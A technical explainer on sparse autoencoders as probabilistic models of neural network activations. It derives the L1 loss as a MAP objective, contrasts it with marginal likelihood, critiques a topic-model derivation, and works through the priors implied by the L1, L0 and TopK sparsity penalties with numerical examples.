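# Sparse autoencoders as probabilistic models of neural network activations

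## What a sparse autoencoder computes and what a generative model is

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger one. Each layer of a language model holds a vector of d numbers, called the activation x, for every token (a word or a piece of a word). An image model holds such a vector for every patch of a picture. The autoencoder rewrites x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Interpretability researchers then study each direction to find out which inputs bring it into use and how removing it changes the larger network's output.

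A generative model is a procedure for drawing data at random. A generative model of activations would give the probability density of every possible activation and the probability that a particular hidden cause contributed to a given activation. Like a sparse autoencoder, it contains a list of directions and a set of weights on them, so some recent papers treat training the autoencoder as fitting the generative model. Whether this is right depends on the details of both.

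### The autoencoder and its loss

The encoder computes m numbers from the activation:

f(x) = ReLU(Vx + c)

Here V is a matrix, c is a vector, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each of the m units is a latent. The decoder turns the latent values back into an approximate activation:

x̂ = Wf(x) + b

The dictionary W is a matrix with d rows and m columns. Each column is one of the directions, and b is a constant offset. Usually m is much larger than d. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 columns on a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained dictionaries of up to 16 million columns on the language model GPT-4.

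Training adjusts V, c, W and b so that a loss, averaged over a great many activations, becomes small:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(x)

The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original activation. The sum of the latent values is a penalty that drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the squared error. This form of loss goes back to work on sparse coding in the 1990s, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same encoder, decoder and two-part loss.

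A small example has two latents and two-dimensional activations. The columns of W are w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), b is zero, and the activation is x = (2, 0.8). The latent values (1.4, 1) reproduce x exactly and sum to 2.4. The values (2, 0) use only one latent, sum to 2, and leave a squared error of 0.64. At λ = 1 the two losses are 2.4 and 2.64, so using both latents gives the lower loss. At λ = 2 they are 4.8 and 4.64, so using one latent gives the lower loss, although the activation and the dictionary are the same.

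The loss needs one more constraint, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty indefinitely without making the latents any sparser. For example, multiplying every column of W by ten and dividing every latent by ten leaves the reconstruction unchanged but reduces the penalty to a tenth. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes two remedies. The usual one fixes the length of every column at one, as with both columns above. The alternative multiplies each latent by the length of its column inside the penalty, so that rescaling no longer lowers the penalty.

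Three later designs change how the latents become sparse. TopK, which Gao and colleagues use, keeps the k largest latents for each activation, sets the others to zero and drops the penalty from the loss. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n activations, so some activations use more latents than others. After training, it switches to a single fixed threshold. JumpReLU, designed by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, keeps a value if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent and otherwise sets it to zero. It penalizes the number of non-zero latents (L0) instead of their sum.

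### Why activations might be sparse sums

People turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons are hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction across many neurons. These directions overlap, but they rarely interfere much with each other if only a few properties are present at a time.

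The linear representation hypothesis is the general form of this idea. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, define it as the existence of a dictionary W and a sparse vector z with x ≈ Wz, under three conditions. There are far more directions than dimensions. The directions have unit length and are nearly at right angles, meaning that the inner product of any two is at most some small ε in size. And at most k entries of z are non-zero, with k far below m. (The two-latent example is too small to satisfy these conditions: it has as many directions as dimensions, and their inner product is 0.6.)

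If the hypothesis holds, the network has features that a dictionary could recover. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) assume that each activation is made up of unknown "network features", and they aim to learn a dictionary with a column close to each one. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both the network's features and the autoencoder's units. It is safer to reserve the word for a property that the network itself represents and to call the autoencoder's units latents, because training a dictionary produces columns whether or not the network represents anything along them.

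### A generative model with two latents

The hypothesis contains no probabilities. Turning it into a generative model, as Mencattini and colleagues do, requires specifying how often each latent vector occurs and replacing the sign ≈ with a definite distribution of errors. Suppose, using the dictionary from the small example, that each of the two latents is independently either 0, with probability 0.9, or 2, with probability 0.1, so that there are only four cases to calculate.

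The prior p(z) is the distribution of the latents before we observe an activation. Here it assigns probability 0.81 to the code (0, 0), 0.09 to each code with one active latent, and 0.01 to (2, 2).

The likelihood p(x|z) is the distribution of the activation x given the latents z. If it is Gaussian with mean Wz and variance σ² = 0.5 in each direction, its density in two dimensions is exp(−‖x − Wz‖²) / π, which falls as the squared reconstruction error grows. The prior and likelihood together define a generative model, which draws a code z from the prior, multiplies it by W, and adds Gaussian noise. A trained autoencoder supplies only the multiplication by W, since neither its encoder nor its decoder specifies how often each code should occur or how the errors should be distributed.

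Now suppose that the activation is again (2, 0.8). The table works through the four codes.

| Code (z₁, z₂) | Prior | Wz | Squared error | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.81 | (0, 0) | 4.64 | 0.003 | 0.0025 | 0.096 |
| (2, 0) | 0.09 | (2, 0) | 0.64 | 0.168 | 0.0151 | 0.582 |
| (0, 2) | 0.09 | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.28 | 0.089 | 0.0080 | 0.307 |
| (2, 2) | 0.01 | (3.2, 1.6) | 2.08 | 0.040 | 0.0004 | 0.015 |

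The marginal likelihood p(x) is the density of the activation after averaging over all the codes. It equals the sum of the table's "prior × likelihood" column, which is 0.0260, and measures how well the model as a whole fits this activation. The activation (−2, 0.8) is just as far from the origin, but neither decoder column points toward that side, and its marginal likelihood is 0.0025, about a tenth as much.

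The posterior p(z|x) is the distribution of the latents once the activation is known. We compute it with Bayes' rule, dividing each entry in the "prior × likelihood" column by the column's sum. The code (2, 0) is the most probable, at 0.582, followed by (0, 2) at 0.307. There is nearly a one in ten chance that no latent was active and the activation is all noise.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution, q, lies from another, p. It is the average of log(q/p), taken under q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. In the table, the divergence of the posterior from the prior is 1.26 (in natural logarithms), which is one measure of how much the activation revealed about the latents. The order matters, since the divergence of the prior from the posterior is 1.45. The divergence also measures the quality of an approximation. An approximation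 to the posterior that put all its probability on (2, 0) would have a divergence of log(1/0.582), or 0.54, from it.

Real latents take a continuous range of values, so the sum over codes becomes an integral, p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz. In *Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based ELBOs*, Velychko, Fischer and colleagues (2023) give this integral for the standard sparse coding model, which has a Laplace prior (a sharp peak at zero with exponential tails on both sides) and Gaussian noise. They know of no closed-form solution. Summing over every code is also impractical, because even if each latent had only two possible values, the largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues would have 2 to the power of 131,072 codes. Statisticians therefore usually maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a quantity that never exceeds log p(x).

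### Four questions to keep apart

Whether a sparse autoencoder is a probabilistic model is four separate questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the single latent vector at which the posterior is highest, (2, 0) in the table. The loss is a MAP objective if there is a prior and a likelihood for which the code with the lowest loss is also the most probable code. Whether they exist is a question of algebra, which measurements of a network can't answer. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) interprets the loss this way, with the squared error as a negative log-likelihood and the penalty as a negative log-prior. An older review, *Representation Learning* (2012), cautions that other Bayesian interpretations fit the same training criterion.

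The marginal likelihood p(x) depends on every row of the table, while a MAP estimate uses only the most probable one, the row for (2, 0), which contributes 0.0151 of the total of 0.0260. *Representation Learning* points out that latent-variable models are normally fitted by maximising p(x), and that learning a dictionary from MAP codes alone departs from this practice. The loss might therefore be a good way to find the most probable code but a poor measure of how well the dictionary accounts for the data.

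Any prior and likelihood read off the loss are claims about how activations arise, and these claims can be false even if the derivation is correct. Lubana and colleagues, for example, accept the MAP reading and derive from it a prior under which the latents at one token are independent of those at the next. They then argue that language does not behave like that.

The latents may not be the network's features, since a model could describe the distribution of activations well even if the network computes with quite different quantities. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes recovering a specified latent structure from identifying the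 computations that the network actually uses, with separate tests for each.

Three practical matters depend on the answers. The first is the choice of λ. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it as a balance between interpretability and accurate reconstruction, and in practice people find the balance by trial. To get JumpReLU autoencoders with about 16, 32 and 64 active latents on Google's Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues tuned the penalty weight until the counts matched, arriving at 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001. In a generative model, the noise variance and the shape of the prior are parameters that one can fit to data. If λ stands for some combination of them, the data might determine its value. But Velychko and colleagues warn that MAP training cannot learn the noise and the sparsity independently of each other, so a MAP reading would not be enough to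 determine λ this way.

Another question is how to compare two autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues looked for a number that could serve as a test loss and found nothing satisfactory. Squared error is not enough on its own. Gao and colleagues call it an unfair comparison between dictionaries of different sizes, since a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach. In their extreme example, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per activation could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing a decoder column wherever an activation might fall, but it would reveal no structure. The average of log p(x) on held-out activations would put both dictionaries on a common scale, provided that each defines a p(x) that can be computed or bounded.

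Finally, a generative model can give the probability that a latent is active, whereas the encoder gives only a value, such as 1.4, with no indication of how far to trust it. Such a probability would help in monitoring a network for a particular feature, a use that Bricken and colleagues foresee, because it would show how sure to be that the feature is present. In the two-latent model, z₁ is active with probability 0.60, the sum of the posterior probabilities of (2, 0) and (2, 2). That figure depends on the prior. If each latent were active one time in a hundred instead of one time in ten, the same activation would give 0.30.

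## The loss as a search for the most probable code

The sparse autoencoder's loss comes from research on vision. In 1996 Olshausen and Field trained a dictionary of 192 columns on small patches of landscape photographs (*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*), minimising squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the coefficients. One of the three penalties they tried was the sum of absolute values, which autoencoders still use. The learned columns were small, oriented patterns that resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex.

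Olshausen and Field introduced the loss as a compromise between preserving information and using few coefficients. They mentioned only in a figure caption that the penalty could also be the negative logarithm of a prior. Olshausen (1996) worked this out in full in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* and credited Harpur and Prager with observing that both terms of the loss can be interpreted probabilistically.

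### From a prior and a likelihood to the loss

The derivation starts from two assumptions. The activation is Wz + b plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each of its d dimensions:

p(x|z) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖x − Wz − b‖² / 2σ²)

The m latents are independent, and each has an exponential prior with rate β, so its average value is 1/β:

p(z) = Πⱼ β exp(−βzⱼ), with every zⱼ ≥ 0

(Olshausen allows negative coefficients, which turns the exponential into a Laplace prior. The one-sided version suits an encoder that ends in a ReLU.)

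By Bayes' rule the posterior is p(x|z) p(z) / p(x). The denominator does not involve z, so the most probable code is the one that maximises the numerator, or equivalently minimises its negative logarithm:

‖x − Wz − b‖² / 2σ² + β Σⱼ zⱼ + (d/2) log(2πσ²) − m log β

The last two terms do not involve z either. Dropping them and multiplying the rest by 2σ², which moves no minimum, leaves

‖x − Wz − b‖² + 2σ²β Σⱼ zⱼ

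This is the autoencoder's loss, with λ = 2σ²β and the encoder output in place of z. A prior and likelihood with the required property therefore exist, and in that sense the loss is a MAP objective.

The formula also means that λ fixes only the product of the noise variance σ² and the prior rate β, so different models can have the same λ. Take λ = 1 in the two-latent example, where w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 0.8). One model with this λ has σ² = 0.5 and β = 1. Another has σ² = 0.05 and β = 10, so it has a tenth of the noise variance and its latents are on average a tenth as large. Both have the same most probable code, (1.09, 0.69), but the second model has less uncertainty around it. This is because the posterior is proportional to exp(−L/2σ²), where L is the loss, so a smaller σ² makes it narrower. Ignoring the cut-off at zero, each latent has a standard deviation of 0.88 under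 the first model and 0.28 under the second.

### One code, with the dictionary fixed

If the dictionary, the noise and the prior are given, minimising the loss is a legitimate way to find a code. The prior is necessary because a dictionary with more columns than dimensions can usually reproduce an activation in many ways. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, describe how the penalty then selects only the columns needed to reproduce a given input. As a result, the code is a nonlinear function of the input, even though the decoder is linear.

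With a Laplace prior and Gaussian noise, the logarithm of the posterior is concave, so the posterior has a single peak, as Velychko and colleagues note. A search that only moves uphill therefore can't get stuck on a lower one. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, point out that the same minimisation was already known in signal processing as basis pursuit denoising, which uses no prior. The probabilistic version gives the constants a meaning. For example, Lewicki and Olshausen set the noise precision 1/σ² to 3,000 because they wanted to encode image patches to about 7.8 bits of precision.

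Olshausen and Field ran this search separately for each image. A sparse autoencoder instead computes the code in a single encoder pass, which may not reach the minimum.

### Learning the dictionary

Learning W is a different problem because it requires maximising the average of log p(x). Olshausen states this objective but replaces its intractable integral over codes with the largest value of p(x|z) p(z), arguing that this value dominates the integral when there is little noise. Lewicki and Olshausen later described the 1996 algorithm as evaluating the posterior only at its maximum, "ignoring the volume".

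A model with one latent and one-dimensional activations is enough to show what the volume does. Let x = wz + noise, where w is a positive number and z has a Laplace prior, p(z) = (β/2) exp(−β|z|). For a given w, the lowest value of (x − wz)² + λ|z| is

λ|x|/w − λ²/4w²

whenever |x| is larger than λ/2w. This quantity falls towards zero as w grows, and no finite w minimises it, which is the autoencoder's rescaling problem in its simplest form.

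The marginal likelihood behaves differently. When the noise is very small, x is practically equal to wz, and its density is

p(x) = (β/2w) exp(−β|x|/w)

The average of log p(x) over the data is log(β/2) − log w − β·mean|x|/w. Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = β·mean|x|, which for β = 1 is the average size of the activations. The table leaves out the constant log(β/2) and uses β = 1 and mean|x| = 2.

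| w | Peak term, −2/w | Volume term, −log w | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| 2 | −1.00 | −0.69 | −1.69 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −1.39 | −1.89 |
| 10 | −0.20 | −2.30 | −2.50 |
| 100 | −0.02 | −4.61 | −4.63 |

MAP training optimizes only the peak term, which improves with each row of the table. The volume term comes from the width of the posterior. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the values of z that could plausibly have produced x span a range of about σ/w. Doubling w halves this range, so less of the prior's probability lies within it, which affects the integral but not the maximum.

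This is why people who train dictionaries by MAP have to control the column lengths themselves. Olshausen calls the normalisation "rather ad hoc", and there is more than one way to do it. Olshausen and Field adjusted the length of each column during training so that every coefficient kept the same variance. That choice fits a prior shared by all latents, with the dictionary absorbing any differences in scale. A sparse autoencoder with unit columns leaves those differences to the latents, so the matching prior should have a separate rate for each latent. Velychko and colleagues note that a model with unit columns and separately learned prior scales describes the same family of distributions as one with free columns and a standard prior. An autoencoder with unit columns and a single λ fixes both the column lengths and the prior scales, so its loss, read as a MAP objective, implies that every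 latent has the same average value, 1/β.

Even with the columns fixed, MAP training cannot learn σ² and β. The two terms dropped earlier, (d/2) log(2πσ²) and −m log β, matter once these parameters can vary, and in the one-latent model with w = 1 they let the peak of p(x|z) p(z) grow without bound in two ways. If σ² shrinks towards zero, the latent reproduces x ever more exactly and the likelihood density at the peak grows without limit. If β grows instead, the best latent becomes zero and the prior density at zero grows without limit. The marginal likelihood of a non-zero activation stays finite in both cases, approaching a Laplace density in the first and a Gaussian in the second. This supports the warning by Velychko and colleagues about MAP training. Learning λ from the data requires the integral, or at least a better approximation to it.

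### The volume term in higher dimensions

For one class of models the integral is exact. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering independent sources from recordings in which they are mixed, and in its basic form it has as many sources as recordings and no noise. With a square, invertible W, each activation has exactly one code, z = W⁻¹x, and the density of x is

log p(x) = Σⱼ log p(zⱼ) − log|det W|

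W maps a unit cube of latents to a region of volume |det W|. With a single latent, |det W| is w and the formula gives the −log w in the table. With m latents, doubling every column of W lowers log p(x) by m log 2 through the determinant, which is enough to stop the columns from growing indefinitely. Olshausen shows that Bell and Sejnowski's 1995 ICA algorithm maximises log p(x).

But the determinant depends on the angles between columns as well as their lengths, so normalising the columns restores only part of it. The two columns of the small example have length one and a determinant of 0.8. They encode x = (2, 0.8) exactly with latents that sum to 2.4. A perpendicular pair, (1, 0) and (0, 1), needs latents that sum to 2.8 and has a determinant of 1. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.4 lower for the first pair, but log p(x) is 0.62 higher, because −log 0.8 adds another 0.22. MAP training with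 unit columns therefore undervalues dictionaries whose columns lie close together.

Sparse autoencoders have many more latents than dimensions, so W has no inverse and no determinant. Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding*, approximate the integral for this case. They find the most probable code ẑ, fit a Gaussian to the peak of the posterior, and use the Gaussian's volume in place of the true one:

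log p(x) ≈ constant + log p(ẑ) − ‖x − Wẑ‖²/2σ² − ½ log det H

H is WᵀW/σ² minus the matrix of second derivatives of log p(z) at ẑ. It measures how sharply the posterior curves at its peak, so a large determinant means a narrow peak and a small volume. In the one-latent model with a non-zero ẑ, H is w²/σ², and the last term is again −log w, up to a constant.

The logarithm of the Laplace prior consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, so its second derivative is zero everywhere else. Away from zero, the prior therefore adds nothing to H, and WᵀW alone has a determinant of zero whenever m exceeds d, because it has m rows but at most d independent ones. Lewicki and Sejnowski make H invertible by smoothing the corner of the prior with a hyperbolic tangent. Lewicki and Olshausen apply the same approximation to images. The first part of their learning rule for W is the rule Olshausen and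 Field used. The second part comes from the volume and makes the separate rescaling step unnecessary.

*Learning Overcomplete Representations* (Lewicki and Sejnowski, 2000) presents the approach as a generalisation of ICA to problems with more sources than mixtures. On two-dimensional data generated from three or four known columns, the method recovered the directions of all the columns but estimated their lengths less precisely, which Lewicki and Sejnowski thought might be due to the approximation. On recorded speech, a learned dictionary with twice as many columns as dimensions needed 2.19 bits per sample, against 3.86 for a Fourier dictionary of the same size. Such comparisons need an estimate of log p(x), which a MAP objective doesn't provide.

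They also report that the 1996 algorithm tended to break down at low noise and with larger dictionaries. This seems to conflict with Olshausen's argument that low noise justifies taking the maximum. The geometry suggests why the argument fails when m exceeds d. As the noise shrinks, the posterior concentrates on the codes that satisfy Wz + b = x. These codes form a set with m − d dimensions, and reducing the noise does not shrink that set. For the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained on their 512 neurons, the set has 130,560 dimensions.

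Suppose, for example, that two latents with exponential priors of rate β have the same column, so that x = z₁ + z₂ without noise. Every split of x between them has the same prior density, β² exp(−βx). The marginal likelihood is this density multiplied by x, because z₁ can take any value from 0 to x. Using the maximum instead of the marginal likelihood therefore omits the factor x, which varies between activations.

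### A topic model as the source of the loss

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) derive the L1 loss from a model of how documents combine themes, rather than from independent exponential latents. They conclude that latents are better understood as themes than as directions for steering a network. Their derivation starts from latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model in which each document has its own mix of topics and each word comes from one topic in the mix. They replace the words with vectors so that the model can generate the embedding of a text or an image.

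For each document, the model draws a vector θ of m topic shares that add up to one from a Dirichlet distribution. It then draws the number of contributions from a Poisson distribution with mean ρ. For each contribution, it picks one topic with the probabilities in θ and multiplies a direction near that topic's column of W by a random strength from a Gamma distribution. The embedding is the sum of the contributions plus Gaussian noise.

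Girrbach and Akata make the contributions very numerous and very weak by sending ρ to infinity and the shape parameter α₀ of the strengths to zero, with ρα₀ held at a constant κ. They also shrink the scatter of directions within a topic to zero. They correctly derive that, in this limit, the total strength of topic j follows a Gamma distribution with shape κθⱼ and rate β. These totals are the latents a₁, …, aₘ. Their sum s has a Gamma distribution with shape κ, and their shares a/s have a Dirichlet distribution with parameters κθ.

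When κ is large, the realised shares a/s lie close to θ, so Girrbach and Akata simplify the model by replacing a/s with θ and write the embedding as sWθ plus noise. To obtain the L1 penalty, they then set κ = 1 and give θ a uniform distribution, but at κ = 1 the realised shares are no longer reliably close to θ. For a topic with θⱼ = 0.5, the realised share has a standard deviation of about 0.05 at κ = 100 and 0.35 at κ = 1. With two equal topics and κ = 1, the realised shares are most often near (1, 0) or (0, 1), and (0.5, 0.5) is the least likely outcome. Keeping κ large would not give the L1 penalty either, because the negative log-prior on s is βs + (1 − κ) log s. At κ = 100 its minimum is at s = 99/β, so it would pull the latents towards a fixed total instead of towards zero.

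The final step has a separate problem. Girrbach and Akata look for the most probable pair (s, θ), find the penalty βs, and rewrite it as β Σⱼ aⱼ, with a = sθ. The two expressions are equal in value, but a probability density changes when its variables do. The codes a whose sum is s form a set whose size grows as s^(m−1), so the same probability is spread more thinly at larger s, and the density of a gains a factor s^(−(m−1)). The correct negative log-prior for a is

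β Σⱼ aⱼ + (m − 1) log Σⱼ aⱼ + constant

Girrbach and Akata use 3,072 latents in their experiments with L1 autoencoders. With that many, doubling their total would raise the second term by 2,129. The second term also falls to minus infinity as the latents approach zero, so the most probable a is zero for every embedding. In the two-latent example with σ² = 0.5 and β = 1, the most probable (s, θ) corresponds to latents of (1.09, 0.69), while the most probable a is (0, 0) for the same model and activation.

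The MAP estimate depends on the coordinates used for the code, whereas p(x) and the posterior probability of any range of codes do not. For example, suppose a single latent z has an exponential prior with rate 1. Its density is highest at z = 0, but the density of y = log z is highest at y = 0, which corresponds to z = 1. The change of scale moves the peak but does not change the probability that the latent lies between any two values.

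This also affects the standard derivation, which gives the penalty βz because it measures density per unit of z. Measured per unit of log z, the same exponential prior gives βz − log z, which is infinite at zero, so latents would never be exactly zero. Measuring density per unit of z is natural because the decoder is linear in z, but it is an assumption beyond the generative model.

The topic model can be changed so that it gives the L1 loss exactly. For general κ, again with a uniform θ, the second term in the prior for a becomes (m − κ) log Σⱼ aⱼ, which vanishes when κ = m. That removes the error in the last step but not the one in the simplification, because with m topics a typical share is about 1/m, and the realised share then varies by roughly as much as its own size. The derivation becomes exact if κ = m and every document has the same mix, with θⱼ = 1/m for every topic. Each latent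 then has an independent exponential prior, and the L1 loss follows in the usual way. But the underlying mix can then no longer differ between documents, which removes most of what makes it a topic model.

The experiments do not depend on the derivation. Girrbach and Akata grouped the latents of trained autoencoders into topics and had a language model rate how well the top words in each topic belonged together. With 50 topics on text, the average rating was 77 out of 100, compared with 70 for the best of eight existing topic models. This is evidence that latents can serve as themes for sorting documents.

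For autoencoders with a fixed number of active latents, such as TopK, the appendix takes another route, which avoids both problematic steps but does not repair the L1 derivation. It keeps the number of contributions finite and puts the prior directly on the latents. Each latent is then a sum of a Poisson number of Gamma-distributed strengths, and its compound Poisson-Gamma prior has two parts. With ρⱼ contributions expected from topic j, the latent is exactly zero with probability exp(−ρⱼ), and otherwise it follows a continuous density. If the strengths are exponential with rate τ, this density is

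exp(−ρⱼ − τa) √(ρⱼτ/a) I₁(2√(ρⱼτa)), for a > 0

where I₁ is a standard special function, the modified Bessel function of order one. Finding the best code under this prior would require a search over all possible supports. Girrbach and Akata treat the fixed number of active latents as an approximation to that search, with the encoder choosing which ones to keep.

Here even a change of units can move the MAP estimate. Zero has a probability, but non-zero values have only a density, and comparing the two gives a penalty of −log(ρⱼτ) for a latent value just above zero. With ρⱼ = 0.1 and τ = 1, the penalty is 2.3. Recording the latent in units ten times larger, and lengthening its column to match, raises τ to 10 and reduces the penalty to zero.

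## The prior that each sparsity penalty implies

If the loss is a MAP objective with noise variance σ², its penalty determines the prior up to a constant, because p(z) is proportional to exp(−penalty/2σ²). Applying this formula to the four common ways of making latents sparse gives the following priors, for m latents:

| Method | Active latents in a draw from the prior | Values of the active latents |
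|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | all m | exponential with rate β |
| L0 penalty (JumpReLU) | varies around an average | flat |
| TopK | exactly k | flat |
| BatchTopK | k on average over a batch | flat |

A flat prior gives every positive value the same density. The prior in the first row never produces a zero, even though autoencoders trained with the corresponding L1 penalty set most latents to zero.

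### L1 and the exponential prior

An exponential distribution assigns zero probability to the value zero. With a dictionary of 16,384 columns, a code drawn from the L1 prior therefore has all 16,384 latents active, whereas a trained autoencoder might use 64 to represent each activation.

Most of the drawn values are also too large to neglect. *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics* (Gribonval, Cevher and Davies, 2011) calculates how much of a long list of Laplace values the largest entries account for. The absolute value of a Laplace variable is exponential, so the formulas apply here too. The largest fraction κ of the entries makes up κ(1 + ln(1/κ)) of the sum and κ(1 + ln(1/κ) + ½ln²(1/κ)) of the squared length. For the largest 64 of 16,384 latents, this is 2.6% of the sum and 8.6% of the squared length. It takes about 3,060 latents to reach half of the sum.

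An activation made of so many small contributions is close to Gaussian. Excess kurtosis is one measure of the difference, and it is 0 for a Gaussian and 6 for an exponential. If the 16,384 columns point in random directions, each coordinate of Wz has an excess kurtosis of about 18/16,384, or 0.001. If only 64 latents were active on average, again with exponential values, it would be about 18/64, or 0.28. A dictionary is hard to learn from near-Gaussian activations because a Gaussian depends only on its mean and covariance. The covariance of the activation is WWᵀ/β² + σ²I, and many dictionaries have the same WWᵀ.

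The zeros in an L1 code come from taking the maximum of the posterior. Suppose that a column has length one and is perpendicular to all the others, and let y be the component of x − b along it. The posterior for its latent is a Gaussian with mean y − σ²β and variance σ², cut off below zero. Its peak is at

z = max(0, y − σ²β)

This function is the soft threshold. It returns exactly zero whenever y is at or below σ²β, even though the posterior puts no probability on exactly zero. With σ² = 0.5, β = 1 and y = 0.5, the posterior's mode is 0 but its mean is 0.56. *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery* (2021) reports the same effect in a regression problem, where draws from the posterior under a Laplace prior were not sparse.

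Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2014), in *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors*, prove that the discrepancy grows with the number of latents. When every true value is zero, the lasso (least squares with an L1 penalty) does well at the usual penalty, which corresponds to β = √(2 ln m)/σ, but the posterior puts almost no probability near the truth. For m = 16,384, this β is 4.4/σ. Even if every y were exactly zero, a typical draw from the posterior would lie about 37σ from the correct code, while the most probable code would be exactly right. Castillo and colleagues conclude that this posterior is useless for quantifying uncertainty. Their proof covers only perpendicular columns of equal length, so it does not apply directly to a dictionary with more columns than dimensions.

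They trace the failure to conflicting demands on β, which has to be large enough to push the inactive latents to zero but small enough to allow for the values of the active ones. At β = 4.4/σ the average latent is 0.23σ, well below the noise. If activations came from this prior and the columns were perpendicular, the most probable code would have 0.6 active latents on average. Lowering β to 3.2/σ would raise that number to 64, but noise would then account for most of the apparent size of a latent that only just passed the threshold.

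Some continuous priors avoid this defect. *Conditions for Posterior Contraction in the Sparse Normal Means Problem* (2015) lists several that recover sparse vectors at close to the best possible rate, including the horseshoe, a distribution with an infinitely high peak at zero and heavy tails. The peak accounts for the many small values and the tails for the few large ones, whereas an exponential prior has only one rate parameter to fit both.

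The same conflict explains shrinkage, the underestimation of active latents. With perpendicular unit columns, the soft threshold subtracts σ²β, or λ/2, from every latent that stays active. At β = 4.4/σ, a latent whose true value is 10σ is estimated at about 5.6σ. Overlap between columns changes the amount subtracted. In the two-latent example, where the exact code is (1.4, 1) and the most probable one is (1.09, 0.69), each latent loses 0.31 instead of 0.5. L1 autoencoders have shown this underestimation in experiments on toy data with known latent values.

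*Statistical Challenges with High Dimensionality*, a survey of variable selection, gives three requirements for a penalty: it should set small coefficients to zero, leave large ones nearly unbiased, and produce estimates that do not jump when the data change slightly. L1 meets the first and third but fails the second, because it shrinks large coefficients too. This shrinkage is appropriate if the latents follow an exponential distribution with rate β, since it then gives the correct posterior mode. But most people who train sparse autoencoders think of a feature as usually absent and occasionally large, and in that case the shrinkage is a mistake.

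### L0 and the spike-and-slab prior

A prior that fits this description makes each latent exactly zero with probability 1 − π and otherwise draws it from a continuous distribution. Statisticians call it a spike-and-slab prior, where the spike is the probability at zero and the slab is the continuous part. With an exponential slab, a latent is zero with probability 1 − π, and its density at a positive value z is πβ exp(−βz). Taking negative logarithms and subtracting the cost of a zero gives the cost of making a latent active:

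ln((1 − π)/π) − ln β + βz

If 64 of 16,384 latents are active on average, π is 1/256 and the first term is ln 255, or 5.54 nats (units of natural logarithm). Multiplying the expression by 2σ² puts it on the scale of the autoencoder's loss. The first two terms then add a fixed amount to the loss for each active latent, which is an L0 penalty, and the third becomes an L1 penalty. JumpReLU training uses only the L0 penalty, so the matching slab is flat.

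A flat slab removes the shrinkage that L1 causes. With perpendicular unit columns and an L0 penalty of weight λ, the best code keeps y unchanged if it is larger than √λ and otherwise sets the latent to zero. The estimate jumps from 0 to √λ at that threshold, so L0 fails the third requirement, continuity, whereas L1's shrinkage makes it fail the second.

Bussmann and colleagues cut the JumpReLU penalty weight λ by a factor of 20 to go from about 16 active latents to about 64. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, with −ln β held at zero, the corresponding change in π lowers the fixed charge only from 6.93 to 5.54 nats, a factor of 1.25. Under the spike-and-slab reading, σ² would have to fall by the remaining factor of 16. Most of the change in λ would therefore reflect a lower assumed noise variance rather than a higher prior probability that a latent is active.

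Holding ln β fixed also hides the prior's dependence on the units of the latents, a problem shared by Girrbach and Akata's compound Poisson-Gamma prior. If all latents are multiplied by ten and the decoder columns are divided by ten to compensate, β falls by a factor of ten and the penalty for each active latent rises by 2.30 nats. Codes with the same number of active latents keep their ranking, but a code with five more active latents than another becomes 11.5 nats worse relative to it.

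The next table shows the effect on one latent whose column is perpendicular to the others, with π = 1/256 and σ = 0.1. In the middle row, the latent's column has length one and β = 1. The table's last two columns show how large the activation's component along the latent's direction must be, in the activation's own units, for the latent to become active by each criterion.

| Latent values recorded as | β | Fixed charge (nats) | Most probable code makes it active above | Probability of being active passes one half at |
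|---|---|---|---|---|
| z/10 | 10 | 3.24 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| z | 1 | 5.54 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 10z | 0.1 | 7.84 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

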